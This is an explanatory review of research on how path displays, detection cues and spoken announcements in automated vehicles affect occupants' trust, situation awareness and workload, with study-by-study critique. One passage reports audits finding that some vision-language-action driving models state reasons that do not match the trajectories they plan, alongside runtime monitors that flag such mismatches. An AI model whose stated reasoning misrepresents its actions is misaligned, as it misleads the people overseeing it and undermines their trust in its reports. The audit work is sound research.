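# How path displays and spoken announcements affect trust in automated vehicles

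## What the cues are and how trust in a car is measured

Automated vehicles are road vehicles in which a computer does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Occupants can feel the vehicle move but cannot see what it plans to do, so designers add transparency cues, which are signals that indicate what the vehicle detects, plans to do or is doing. A path display uses arrows, a line or a band to show where the vehicle plans to go in the next few seconds. It can appear on a cabin screen or on a head-up display, which projects graphics into the driver's forward view. An augmented-reality head-up display aligns those graphics with the road. A spoken announcement is a recorded or text-to-speech message about a manoeuvre or the reason for it. Detection cues, such as a box around a pedestrian, mark what the vehicle has recognised. Researchers test whether these cues keep people aware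 of what the vehicle is doing and whether the resulting trust is justified.

A left turn across oncoming traffic, at a junction with no green arrow, shows what each cue contributes. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a taxonomy of 21 driving behaviours, gives this turn the highest safety load. The car has to track the oncoming vehicle, pedestrians on the near and far crosswalks, the signal and the right of way at the same time. Without a cue, an occupant sees the oncoming car and feels their own car creep. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a Tesla driver who supervised Full Self-Driving Beta recalled "waiting for it to decide what it's going to do" while a good gap went by.

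With a path display, the same occupant sees a line curve across the oncoming lane and into the side street. The line shows where the car will go but not when, unless the designer also ends it at the waiting point or colours it by planned acceleration. The announcement "turning left after the oncoming car" gives the order of events and a reason for the wait, but no exact route. At 150 words a minute, its six words take about 2.4 seconds to say, during which an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres.

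### How a plan becomes a line or a sentence

The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's movements, produces a trajectory, which is a list of points for the car to reach at fixed times. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes each point by its forward distance, sideways distance and heading relative to the car. Graphics software joins the points and projects them into the camera image. For a level camera at height *h* above a flat road, a ground point at distance *Z* ahead and *X* to the side appears *fX/Z* pixels sideways from the image centre and *fh/Z* pixels below the horizon, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Dividing by *Z* makes the two edges of a path converge towards a vanishing point. Texas Instruments (2020) reproduced this effect for the guide lines in a reversing camera.

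Small errors in this step grow with distance. With a camera 1.4 metres up and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point on the road 40 metres away appears 35 pixels below the horizon. If the car's nose dips by one degree under braking and the software does not correct for it, a graphic meant for 40 metres appears to lie on the road at about 27 metres.

An accurately drawn path line can still mislead, because the plan may include more than one course. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) presents a planner for conflicts such as an oncoming driver who may cut left across the automated car's path. Nobody can know at the moment of planning whether that driver will brake, so the planner prepares one course for each case. A display with one line leaves out one of them. A more serious problem is that the planner relies on what the sensors have recognised. If they miss a motorcycle, the line runs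 straight through it while still matching the plan. This is a silent failure, an error that the vehicle does not detect and so gives no warning of. A driver who compares the line with the road may catch it.

Announcements use a different part of the software. In the simplest design, the planner stores a state such as "yield" and the object that triggered it, and a program looks up a stock phrase. Fortune (2017) described an early case in which Waymo's self-driving minivan stopped for someone about to cross, and its screen showed "yielding to pedestrians" and lit up the crosswalk. Errors in perception carry over into stock phrases, which can also be too vague. If two cars are approaching, the listener can't tell which one "after the oncoming car" refers to. The plan can also change after the announcement has started.

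Some newer driving models write their own explanations. These vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both text and a trajectory, but the text can be plausible without having influenced the trajectory. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model selected the action, and reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

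In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used recorded driving scenes to measure the gap between a model's stated decision and the trajectory it plans. They took scenes in which the model's text committed it to going left or right, and checked on which side its trajectory ended. AutoVLA followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5, a model from NVIDIA, did so in 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. This test is imprecise, because a trajectory adjusted slightly to the left on a right-hand bend may still end on the right. But the end points of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" trajectories differed by a median of only 0.01 metres, against 7.06 for AutoVLA. In a second test, the researchers rewrote the stated decision and let the model plan again.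 Alpamayo-1.5 was the most responsive of the four models to changed meaning, but the largest such effect was about a fifth of the change produced by blanking the cameras.

*Commit2Drive* (2026) summarises other audits with similar findings, and mentions monitors that flag or reject a mismatch while the car is running. These findings mean that a fluent sentence from such a model is weak evidence of what the car will do next, but they don't show that any car on sale reads out false reasons.

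### Drivers who may have to act and passengers who cannot

The purpose of a cue depends on what the occupant can do in response. The usual reference for this is the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). This revision clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). The joint international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision. The roles and examples below follow *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a review of how researchers define and measure trust.

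| SAE level | Example | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blind spot warning, automatic emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Adaptive cruise control or lane centring | Drives and supervises |
| 2 | Both at once | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 3 | Traffic jam chauffeur | Need not watch the road, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Driverless taxi within a limited area | Passenger |
| 5 | Driverless taxi anywhere a person could drive | Passenger |

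A Level 2 driver needs a cue early enough to compare the plan with the road and step in. The 2024 text of UN Regulation No 171 requires Level 2 systems to inform the driver of ongoing and intended manoeuvres, and their messages must encourage understanding of the system's "intended control outputs". For a manoeuvre that the system starts by itself, the notice should come at least 3 seconds ahead where possible. The rules on these system-initiated manoeuvres have since changed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, lists an adopted series of amendments that provides for them. A later entry records a decision to remove references to such manoeuvres from the regulation to prevent misreading.

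At Level 3 the driver may be reading when the car reaches its limits. A path display does little if the driver isn't watching it. The driver first needs an alert, then information that helps them understand the scene quickly before takeover, the moment they resume control. Some experiments describe a Level 3 driver as someone who monitors the system, which is closer to SAE Level 2, so their results may not fully apply to true Level 3 driving.

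A passenger at Level 4 has no such task. Motor1's *Arizona Woman Tries Waymo For The First Time* describes a robotaxi in Phoenix that inched into oncoming traffic on a left turn while its passengers screamed. A cue might have told them whether the car was about to wait or go, but they could not have changed the turn. Passengers need enough information to understand an odd stop or a hesitation, and to judge whether they want to ride again. Waymo's passenger screen draws the car's trajectory as a green path, according to Google Design's *Trusting driverless cars*, and its designers wanted to show riders that the car detects the people around it. For vehicles at these levels, *Trust in automated vehicles* predicts that the main problem will be too little trust, which leads to disuse. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for such vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules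 clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### The terms and their measures

Most of this research follows John Lee and Katrina See (2004) in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is what the person does, and a driver may rely on a system they distrust because they are busy or short of time. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the vehicle can do, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. Calibrated trust is high where the vehicle is reliable and low where it is not, so a cue that raises trust everywhere can make calibration worse.

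Researchers most often measure trust with questionnaires, which vary widely in length. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) measured trust by agreement with two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", on a scale from 1 to 5. Longer scales measure trust and distrust separately, or cover the system's performance, process and purpose. Two trust scales may measure different things, and *Trust in automated vehicles* finds that many methods of measuring trust lack objectivity, reliability or validity.

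Trust ratings also depend on when researchers ask for them. The same review describes a 2015 road study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, so a single simulator session measures trust while it is still changing. Later studies measure trust more often. *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a simulator dataset, contains ten trust ratings from each participant's first drive and seven from the second. However, each question reminds the participant to think about trust.

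Situation awareness means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. In a left turn, for example, it means seeing an oncoming car, realising that it has priority and expecting one's own car to wait. Researchers can test this with freeze-and-ask probes. They stop the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask where the nearest vehicle was or what the car was about to do. The answers can be marked right or wrong, which is an advantage. But the pauses interrupt the drive, participants learn from the questions what to look out for, and the method cannot be used in live traffic. Participants can instead rate their own awareness, for example with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which covers the demands of the situation, the attention they had available and their understanding. However, people who missed a motorcycle do not know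 that they missed it, and may rate themselves highly.

Workload is the mental effort a person spends on a task. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) has six items, covering mental demand, physical demand, time demand, performance, effort and frustration. Many studies use only some of them. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* used only the mental demand item, on a scale from 1 to 20, so its "workload" is narrower than an average of all six items.

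Other measures record what people do, and the most developed of these is gaze. A 2016 study by Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues found that drivers who reported more trust monitored the automation less often. Gaze is harder to interpret when there is a path display, because a moving graphic attracts the eye whether or not the driver is checking on the car. The screen's position also matters, because UN Regulation No 171 does not count the dashboard and instrument panel as areas relevant to driving. A driver who studies a path there for five seconds at more than 10 km/h should get a request to look up.

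Takeover time is measured from a request, or from the first visible sign of a hazard, to the driver's first real steering or braking input. In a silent failure there is no request, so the researcher has to decide when to start timing. A short takeover time does not prove good judgement, because a startled driver may brake quickly for no reason. The measure does not apply to a passenger without controls.

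*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) includes heart rate variability among its measures of trust, along with gaze and the use of automation. Bodily signals seem more objective than self-reports, but they can still fail to detect what they are meant to measure. The title of *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) states one such failure.

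### When ratings and hands disagree

Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaires with behaviour in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*. They analysed video of 25 licensed drivers in a simulator at Old Dominion University in Virginia. Each driver met eight near-misses at junctions and motorway merges, in which an experimenter drove the other vehicle. The simulated car behaved identically for everyone, but the researchers told one group that they were supervising a Level 2 system and the other that they were using a Level 3 system. Participants filled in two trust questionnaires before and after the drives. The researchers also scored participants' hand positions from 1 (both hands at rest off the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand on top of the wheel) at five moments, from 1.5 seconds before a collision alert to half a second after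 it. They took higher hand positions as a sign of lower trust.

The Level 2 and Level 3 groups differed clearly in hand position, with average scores of 3.60 and 2.45 (p = 0.007). Their questionnaire ratings did not differ clearly, averaging 3.56 and 3.70 on one scale and 6.88 and 8.53 on the other (p = 0.19). Within each group, hand position was almost unrelated to the ratings. In the only significant correlation, Level 3 drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher, the opposite of what would be expected.

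The design of Petkac and colleagues' study does not fully support their conclusion that behaviour may capture parts of trust that questionnaires overlook. The experimenters told the Level 2 group, but not the Level 3 group, to keep their hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake, so the instructions may largely explain the difference in hand position. The study also reports that hands moved gradually upwards as the hazard approached, but the effect is tiny, and its F value, with the corrected degrees of freedom, gives a p of about 0.08 rather than the printed 0.03. Similar ratings among 25 people do not establish equal trust either, since a sample of that size can easily miss a moderate difference.

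The mismatch still matters for experiments on cues, many of which end with a questionnaire. If drivers rate a car as more trustworthy after seeing its path, their stated attitude has changed, but the rating doesn't show whether they would look up sooner, or brake when the displayed path runs into a motorcycle. At Level 2 or 3, that behaviour is what affects safety, and only a study that records it, including at moments when the car is wrong, can measure it. Ratings are more useful for Level 4 passengers, who have no takeover to perform and whose comfort is part of the cue's purpose, but whether they book a second ride is much better evidence than a rating after the first.

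## What theories of trust and attention predict

Whether an increase in trust on a questionnaire is desirable depends on how well the car was driving at the time. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe the fit between trust and a system's capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A driver with poor resolution trusts the car almost equally on a clear motorway and in thick fog. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A driver may trust the car's lane keeping but doubt its left turns, or grow wary as the car enters roadworks and relax after leaving them.

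Trust of this kind depends on information about the system's performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A path display provides evidence about performance because an occupant can compare the planned path with the car's movement. A spoken reason for the car's actions gives some information about process. Neither conveys purpose, such as whether the designers meant the system only for motorways.

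Lee and See argue that trust rests on analogy and feeling as well as reasoning, and that feeling influences reasoning more than reasoning influences feeling. A cue can therefore raise trust without conveying anything about the system's capability. In a 2001 study they describe, more realistic images in a target-detection aid raised trust and made people rely more on its cueing. Pilots in a 1999 study were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A crisp path line that follows the road surface could have the same effect in a car. A conversational voice may also lead people to attribute human qualities to the system and expect too much of it. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust, not greater trust".

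Trust also lags behind changes in a system's performance. In a 1994 analysis by Lee and Neville Moray, a first-order differential equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how operators relied on automation. A simple equation of this type is *dT/dt = (T\* − T)/τ*, where *T* is current trust, *T\** is the level that the system's present performance warrants, and *τ* sets how fast trust adjusts. After performance changes, trust moves 63% of the way to its new level in time *τ*. If *τ* were ten minutes and the roadworks took two minutes to cross, trust would have moved only 18% of the way by the time the car left them. A cue could shorten the delay by alerting the occupant to the change before the car's behaviour reveals it.

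### Level and gap in a worked example

Suppose an experiment measures trust from 0 to 100, both when the car has judged the scene correctly and when it has got something wrong. Some participants have no cue, some have cue A and some have cue B.

| Display | Mean trust, car right | Mean trust, car wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Cue A | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Cue B | 65 | 35 | 30 |

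Cue A raises trust by 15 points whether the car is right or wrong, so people also trust the car more when they should not. Cue B raises trust by 5 points when the car is right and lowers it by 20 when the car is wrong, which widens the gap in trust between the two cases. Only this gap, which corresponds to Lee and See's resolution, shows that trust tracks the car's performance.

Averaging trust over the whole drive hides this difference. If the car is right 95% of the time, average trust is about 60 without a cue, 75 with A and 64 with B, so A looks better in a single rating at the end. If the researchers make the car fail half the time, the averages are 57.5 without a cue, 72.5 with A and 50 with B, and B seems to have damaged trust.

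An experiment in which the car always drives correctly provides data only for the "car right" column, where A beats B by ten points. Adding participants would not help, because measuring calibration requires comparing trust when the car is right with trust when it is wrong. A proper test measures trust in both situations, with and without the cue, and compares the gaps. B widens the gap by 25 points, while A does not change it.

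A wide gap between trust ratings is not enough to make a driver look up. A driver who stops reading only when trust drops below 50 would look up with cue B but keep reading if the ratings were 95 and 65, even though the gap is the same. Cue A can help when passengers distrust a very reliable robotaxi, because raising their trust brings it closer to the level its reliability justifies.

### What each cue tells the occupant

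*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) presents the standard model of situation awareness, in which comprehension builds on perception, and projection builds on comprehension. An occupant who has not noticed a cyclist cannot understand why the car is slowing or foresee that it will swing out. Attention and working memory limit how much a person can take in, and every cue added to support awareness uses some of that capacity. According to *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018), many failures of situation awareness start at the perception level because the system did not present the information clearly.

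Endsley's model describes a person's awareness of a situation. Chen, Procci and colleagues adapted it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014) to describe what a machine should reveal about itself. Their work at the US Army Research Laboratory concerned military robots and planning software. Level 1 of their model covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it has considered, and Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, with their likelihood and uncertainty. These levels are unrelated to the SAE levels of automation. The table applies both models to a car that has caught up with a cyclist.

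| Cue | Example | What it supports in the occupant (Endsley) | What it reveals about the car (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection cue | A box around the cyclist | Perception | Level 1: what the car has detected |
| Reason | "Waiting for a gap to pass the cyclist" | Comprehension | Level 2: reasoning |
| Path display | A line curving round the cyclist | Projection | Level 1: planned action |
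| Spoken announcement | "Moving out to overtake" | Projection | Level 1: planned action |
| Confidence display | The line fades when the car is unsure | Projection | Level 3: likely outcome and uncertainty |

The two models differ on path displays and spoken announcements. Both cues help the occupant anticipate where the car will go, but neither indicates how likely the manoeuvre is to succeed. An ordinary path display leaves out the Level 3 information, which a supervising driver needs most.

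Endsley's model and that of Chen and colleagues also differ on whether a person needs every level. Chen and colleagues argue that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. The later *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the model's levels as independent, whereas Endsley's are cumulative. On this view, a driver with three seconds to judge an overtaking move can do without the reason for it, while a passenger puzzled by a long stop may want little more than the reason for the stop.

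Detection cues such as boxes around road users have their own weakness, which is that the only sign of a missed pedestrian is a missing box. Lee and See draw on a distinction between automation that signals a problem and automation that signals that all is well, which requires the person to act when the signal is missing. A hazard warning is of the first type, while the boxes are of the second because each one means "detected". A 2001 study found that people were more cautious with automation that signals problems.

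In the transparency model, Chen and colleagues expect a clear view of an unreliable system to lower trust, so more information does not always mean more trust. They judge a display by what people do. Accepting a correct suggestion is proper use, accepting a wrong one is misuse, and overriding a correct one is disuse. For a car, the behavioural version of the gap is the difference between how often drivers let it continue when it is right and how often they do so when it is wrong.

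Experiments with military simulations give the model some support, but they also suggest that adding information does not always help. In one series that the 2018 article reviews, software called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy. When participants knew little about the alternative route, adding a short reason such as "dense fog ahead" made them less complacent and improved their choices. When the software also gave the age of the information ("1 hour"), which was harder to interpret, complacency returned to about where it had been with no reason, choices got worse, and reported trust was higher than with the short reason alone. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Reasons helped little and seemed to hurt the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

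In a 2016 experiment, students reviewing plans for unmanned vehicles were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when the display included reasons, predictions and uncertainty. A later replication again found the best performance with the fullest display, but people took longer to respond. Unlike a planner at a desk, a driver approaching a junction may not have that extra time.

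### Eyes, ears and memory

Multiple-resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed from the 1980s onwards, proposes that people have several partly separate pools of mental resources, and that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same pool. The pools differ by sense (sight or hearing), by form of information (spatial or verbal) and by stage (perceiving and thinking, or responding). Vision divides further into focal vision, which picks out detail, and ambient vision, which registers movement and orientation across the wider scene. In Wickens's 2002 version, interference is the sum of the tasks' total demand and the overlap in the resources they use.

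Watching the road and reading a path display are both visual and spatial tasks, so they compete for the driver's attention. A head-up display shortens the eye movement, but the driver still has to attend to both the line and the traffic beyond it. A spoken announcement leaves the eyes free but competes with conversation, phone calls and podcasts, which also use hearing and language. The driver has to hold an announcement in working memory once it ends, whereas a line stays on the screen and can be checked again.

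*Human Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles*, a 2021 review, recommends that interfaces require only peripheral attention from drivers who don't need to supervise the vehicle. A path display fits this advice badly because drivers need focal vision to tell a gentle curve from a sharp one. The theory also does not explain why a sudden voice can interrupt a driver who is watching the road closely, even though listening and watching use different senses.

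Trust affects how people divide their attention. Lee and See describe a study from 2000 in which pilots used a display that predicted aircraft movements. Knowing that the display was only partly reliable helped them calibrate their trust and divide their attention sensibly between the prediction and the raw data. In a car, the path line is the prediction and the road is the raw data. A driver who believes the line is always right has little reason to check it against the road.

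People are even less likely to check automation when they have other tasks. In aviation studies, participants caught almost all of the automation's failures when monitoring it was their only task, but they missed more when they had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable. This result held with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, although researchers had first suspected that it was due to inexperienced participants or an unrealistic number of faults.

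### Experience as a range of situations

*Trust in automated vehicles* proposes measuring what drivers learn from using a car by counting the distinct situations in which they have been able to judge the system, because kilometres are a poor measure. Someone who has let the car follow motorway bends for a year may still know little about how it handles roundabouts. The count includes malfunctions and recoveries from them, because a driver who takes over after a sensor fault learns where the car's limits are and whether they can cope. Drivers tend to forget limits they have read about in the manual but never experienced on the road.

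Situations are harder to count than kilometres because, as the review notes, there is no agreed way to tell when one ends and the next begins. Even so, the argument implies that drivers have fewer errors to learn from as cars improve. A detection cue could make up for some of this lost experience. If the box around a pedestrian flickers while the car is driving well, the driver learns of a weakness without a near-miss.

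Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020) show in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?* why one overall trust rating is too coarse. Three engineers estimated how reliably their automated Renault Twizy would handle nine urban scenes. Sixty-two students and staff at the University of Twente in the Netherlands then approached the same scenes in a simulator and rated how confident they were that the car could handle each one. Their trust was lower than the engineers' ratings in three scenes, including a crosswalk and a roadblock, and higher in two, a junction and an uphill road. There was no clear difference in the other four.

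The benchmark in this study is weak, since it consists of three people's opinions about a car still in development. But the rise in participants' general trust, from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale, doesn't depend on that benchmark. The simulator paused before each difficult moment played out, so smooth driving up to that point was enough to raise trust, even though participants never saw whether the car coped.

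### Predictions that experiments can test

If much of a path display's effect on trust comes from how it makes people feel, a polished version should raise trust more than a plain one that shows the same path. This extra trust should be about as large when the car is wrong as when it is right. If only the information matters, the two versions should produce the same trust ratings.

Detection cues should widen the gap only for drivers who compare the screen with the road, which researchers can test with eye tracking. Drivers who look back and forth should notice a missing box, though even they should react more slowly to it than to an explicit warning. Drivers who look mostly at the screen should do no better than drivers without the cue.

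Multiple-resource theory predicts that the better cue depends on what the driver is already seeing and hearing. Path displays should interfere most with driving in dense traffic, and announcements should be least effective during conversation. If a path display delayed responses to hazards just as much on an empty road, competition with the traffic for visual attention would not explain the delay. The aviation results also imply that participants who only have to watch the car will catch more of its errors than drivers who are using a phone, so studies that give participants no other task will overestimate the safety of any cue.

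Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results harmed trust more than a large but constant one. A path display or announcement that warns of an awkward but safe manoeuvre should therefore reduce the loss of trust that follows it. This would help a nervous passenger, but the prediction covers only the level of trust, not how well that trust matches the vehicle's capabilities.

The argument about experience predicts that what people learn from a cue in one situation will transfer poorly to others. People who use a cue to learn when to doubt the car at roundabouts should be no better at judging when to trust it at roadworks, unless the cue has also taught them something general, such as that the car struggles to detect partly hidden objects. What people learn from reasons should therefore carry over to new situations better than what they learn from path lines. To test this,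 researchers would have to train people in some situations and test them in others, with the car making mistakes in both.

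## Experiments with path displays when the car drives correctly

In most experiments on path displays, the car makes no serious mistakes. These experiments can show whether a display changes trust in a car that drives well, but not whether it helps people match their trust to the car's reliability. Results on whether path displays raise trust are also inconsistent. In a 2022 experiment by researchers at Ulm University in Germany, a path display lowered trust, but in their 2023 experiment it raised trust.

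### One city drive with eight sets of graphics

For *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) filmed a ride through the busy centre of Ulm with a phone and overlaid graphics that imitated an augmented-reality windshield. The graphics matched three stages of driving software. Detection cues coloured pedestrians and cyclists red, other vehicles blue and signposts yellow. Prediction cues used the colour of a circle above each pedestrian to show whether the software predicted that the person would cross, and arrows to show each vehicle's expected route. Another set of arrows showed the car's own planned path. The arrows shaded from blue to pink as certainty decreased.

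The researchers made eight versions, one for each combination of the three kinds of graphics, including none. Each of 216 people in the US watched one version. Only about 27 people saw each version, but about half the sample saw any given kind of graphic, so comparisons by kind are more sensitive than comparisons between single versions. The table shows some of the clearest results. The last column divides each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings varied.

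| Rating | Scale | Graphic | Average with it | Average without it | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1–5 | Own path | 3.11 | 3.54 | −0.43 |
| Mental demand | 1–20 | Predictions | 12.40 | 9.89 | +0.48 |
| "Too many visualizations" | 1–7 | Predictions | 4.16 | 2.53 | +0.91 |
| Car recognises all pedestrians | 1–7 | Predictions | 4.51 | 5.65 | −0.72 |
| Car steers well | 1–7 | Predictions | 5.64 | 5.99 | −0.30 |

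The car drove identically in all eight versions, yet people who saw predictions rated its steering lower. Pedestrians are hard to predict, and some of the software's predictions were wrong. Colley and colleagues plausibly suggest that the circles may have led viewers to check the car's predictions against their own, which took effort, and that the mistakes they found may have lowered their opinion of the car's other abilities.

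The lower trust among people who saw the car's own path is harder to explain. The researchers drew this path by hand, so it contained no software errors for viewers to notice. The colours may have lowered trust, because the instructions printed in the article do not explain them. Viewers could have taken a path that shades into pink as a sign that the car was unsure of its plan. A path can also show a change of course without showing its cause. Adding the path made the reasons for the car's behaviour seem less clear to viewers without detection cues but clearer to viewers with them (p = 0.023).

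That last pattern is weak evidence. The researchers analysed about 30 ratings and tested each for the effects of the three graphics and their combinations. In roughly 200 tests, about ten would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The drop in trust, with a p of 0.001, is less likely to be due to chance, although the researchers found no significant difference in trust between any two of the eight versions.

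Colley and colleagues interpreted their results as a sign of overtrust in automated vehicles. Almost no version scored higher than the one without graphics, so either participants' trust was already well founded, or they trusted a car they did not understand. The researchers chose the second explanation because participants reported only moderate interest in automated cars and probably knew little about how the cars work.

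This argument has several gaps. Showing overtrust requires a measure of the car's abilities, and the study has none. The researchers ran the recognition software on the finished footage, so its errors had no effect on the driving. Average trust without the path was only about half a point above the middle of the scale. With 27 people per version and a strict correction for comparing 28 pairs, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. It could easily have missed a version that did moderately better than no graphics.

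People who saw no predictions rated the car's ability to recognise pedestrians higher than people who saw the software's predictions did. The lower rating might be more accurate for a car that really used this software.

### A working planner and a longer ride

A year later, the Ulm group published two more online experiments. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) first showed 280 people a two-minute simulated city ride. Twelve groups saw predicted paths in different shapes, colours and degrees of transparency, and a thirteenth group of 21 people saw none. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, perceived safety or workload. Viewers felt they understood the situation better with a single line than with two lines marking the edges of the car (14.44 against 12.95). One participant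 said that the two lines could easily be mistaken for headlights.

The researchers then showed 238 people almost seven minutes of real traffic, overlaid with the output of working planning and prediction software. Participants saw the car's own planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. This time the car's own path raised trust. The predicted paths of other vehicles raised perceived safety. Participants also rated the car's steering and speed control higher when they saw the graphics.

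Several differences between the experiments could explain why showing the car's own path helped in 2023 but not in 2022. The later video included roundabouts and an intersection, where the path showed which exit the car would take and a passenger could not tell this from the road. Viewers also had many chances to see the car follow the line because the video was long. The researchers told them in advance that blue meant high certainty and red meant low. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so it is unclear which of them matters.

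The predictions also changed, covering both pedestrians and vehicles in 2022 but only vehicles in 2023, when the software drew just the most likely of six possible routes for each vehicle. Viewers therefore had fewer predictions to read and check. The predictions were not very precise, as the software's predicted final positions were off by 4.19 metres on a benchmark of recorded traffic. Viewers may have felt safer because they could see that the car was tracking other vehicles, whether or not it predicted their movements accurately.

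A person drove the car in the footage, and the researchers calculated the planned path after the ride. The line therefore shows what the planner would have done rather than what the driver did. Any mismatch between the line and the car's movement would probably have made the car look less reliable, so it is unlikely to explain the rise in trust. But the experiment did not test how people respond when they watch a car carry out its own plan.

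### One path or several

Software that evaluates several possible futures could show more than one. *Trust and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Peillard and colleagues, 2025) compared displays of single and multiple predicted paths and destinations in an online study with prerecorded videos. Trust and perceived safety were highest with a single path, and viewers found displays with several possible destinations less clear and less helpful.

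This result is consistent with the complaints about clutter in the 2022 Ulm experiment, but it does not show which design is safer. A single line is easier to read partly because it leaves out any alternative course the planner has prepared. This may suit passengers, who cannot act on the alternative, but a supervising driver may need to know that the car could still stop halfway through the turn.

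Tran and colleagues also tested where graphics should appear. They showed time-to-contact information (how soon the car would reach something) either at a fixed place on the screen or attached to the scene. Attaching it to the scene improved trust, perceived safety and how easily viewers could detect objects. The same may hold for paths, but the improvement could come from making clear which road user, such as a cyclist, a number refers to. A path on a map doesn't have that ambiguity.

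Colley and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Tamara von Sawitzky and colleagues used a simulated augmented-reality windshield to show a car's route on a map, on the road or both. These displays raised trust significantly, but they contained no information about uncertainty.

In another of their 2025 studies, Tran and colleagues compared five ways of highlighting objects against no highlighting in five driving scenes. The best choice depended on the scene, with boxes and spotlights more effective when something blocked the view or the situation was ambiguous. An average over a whole drive would hide this difference, because in most scenes everyone may already see what matters.

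### Less stress or more awareness

A path display might make a ride more comfortable even if it gives people little information about the ride. In the video experiment *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024), 394 people in Australia watched six 10-to-15-second clips of automated driving. The clips had no display, a path display, or a path display with blue boxes around road users who were likely to contribute to a crash. Compared with no display, participants were less stressed with the path display, found it more useful and were more willing to use automated vehicles in future. Adding the boxes further increased perceived usefulness and willingness to use the vehicles.

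The researchers also measured trust and situation awareness, but the abstract reports no gain in either, so the experiment is evidence about comfort and acceptance. Lower stress is a benefit in itself for a passenger, but the participants were supposed to be monitoring the car. A driver who feels calmer but is no more aware of the situation may check the road less often.

The video experiment appears to have used the same sample as a photo experiment on these displays. Both had 394 participants in Australia, with an average age of 28.24 years. The photo experiment had 253 women (64%), but according to its abstract, the video experiment had 64% men, so one of the two probably has the figures reversed. If the participants were the same, similar results in both experiments would not count as a replication with new people.

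*Catch My Drift* (Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll, 2018) provides stronger evidence on awareness, because it tested what participants had noticed. In a simulator at the Technical University of Munich, 32 people sat in front of a projected city that adjusted to their head movements. The simulated car took them past hazards such as a child crossing against a red light, and it handled every hazard. Each person took four drives of about three minutes, with and without an explanatory windshield display, in clear weather and in fog. The researchers paused the simulation at chosen moments and asked questions such as why the car had just slowed down.

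In clear weather, participants scored 70% on knowledge of the street with the display and 50% without it. In fog, they scored 65% with it and 39% without it. These are differences of 0.74 and 1.13 standard deviations. Scores were higher in fog with the display than in clear weather without it. With the display, trust on a seven-point scale rose from 4.62 to 5.53 in clear weather and from 4.12 to 5.38 in fog.

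The size of the gain depends partly on the scoring. Participants earned points for naming real threats and lost none for naming false ones, so a display that encouraged them to report more threats could raise the score. The display also showed both what the car had detected and its driving decisions, so the study does not show how much a path alone would help.

Across the whole study, people who rated themselves as more aware tended to score higher, but this relationship was weak when the display was on. In clear weather with the display, people who felt they had perceived more scored slightly lower. Feeling informed by a display is therefore poor evidence of having noticed the hazards. This may help explain why the 2022 Ulm experiment, which relied on self-rated awareness, found no overall difference between its eight versions.

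### Six rides in three days

A display that confuses people at first may become useful with practice. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch videos of a morning and an evening commute on each of three days. The videos showed the detection cues and pedestrian predictions from the 2022 experiment, including their mistakes. Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days and were higher in the evening sessions than in the morning ones. However, participants had mixed reactions to the graphics because the software was inconsistent at detecting pedestrians and predicting whether they would cross.

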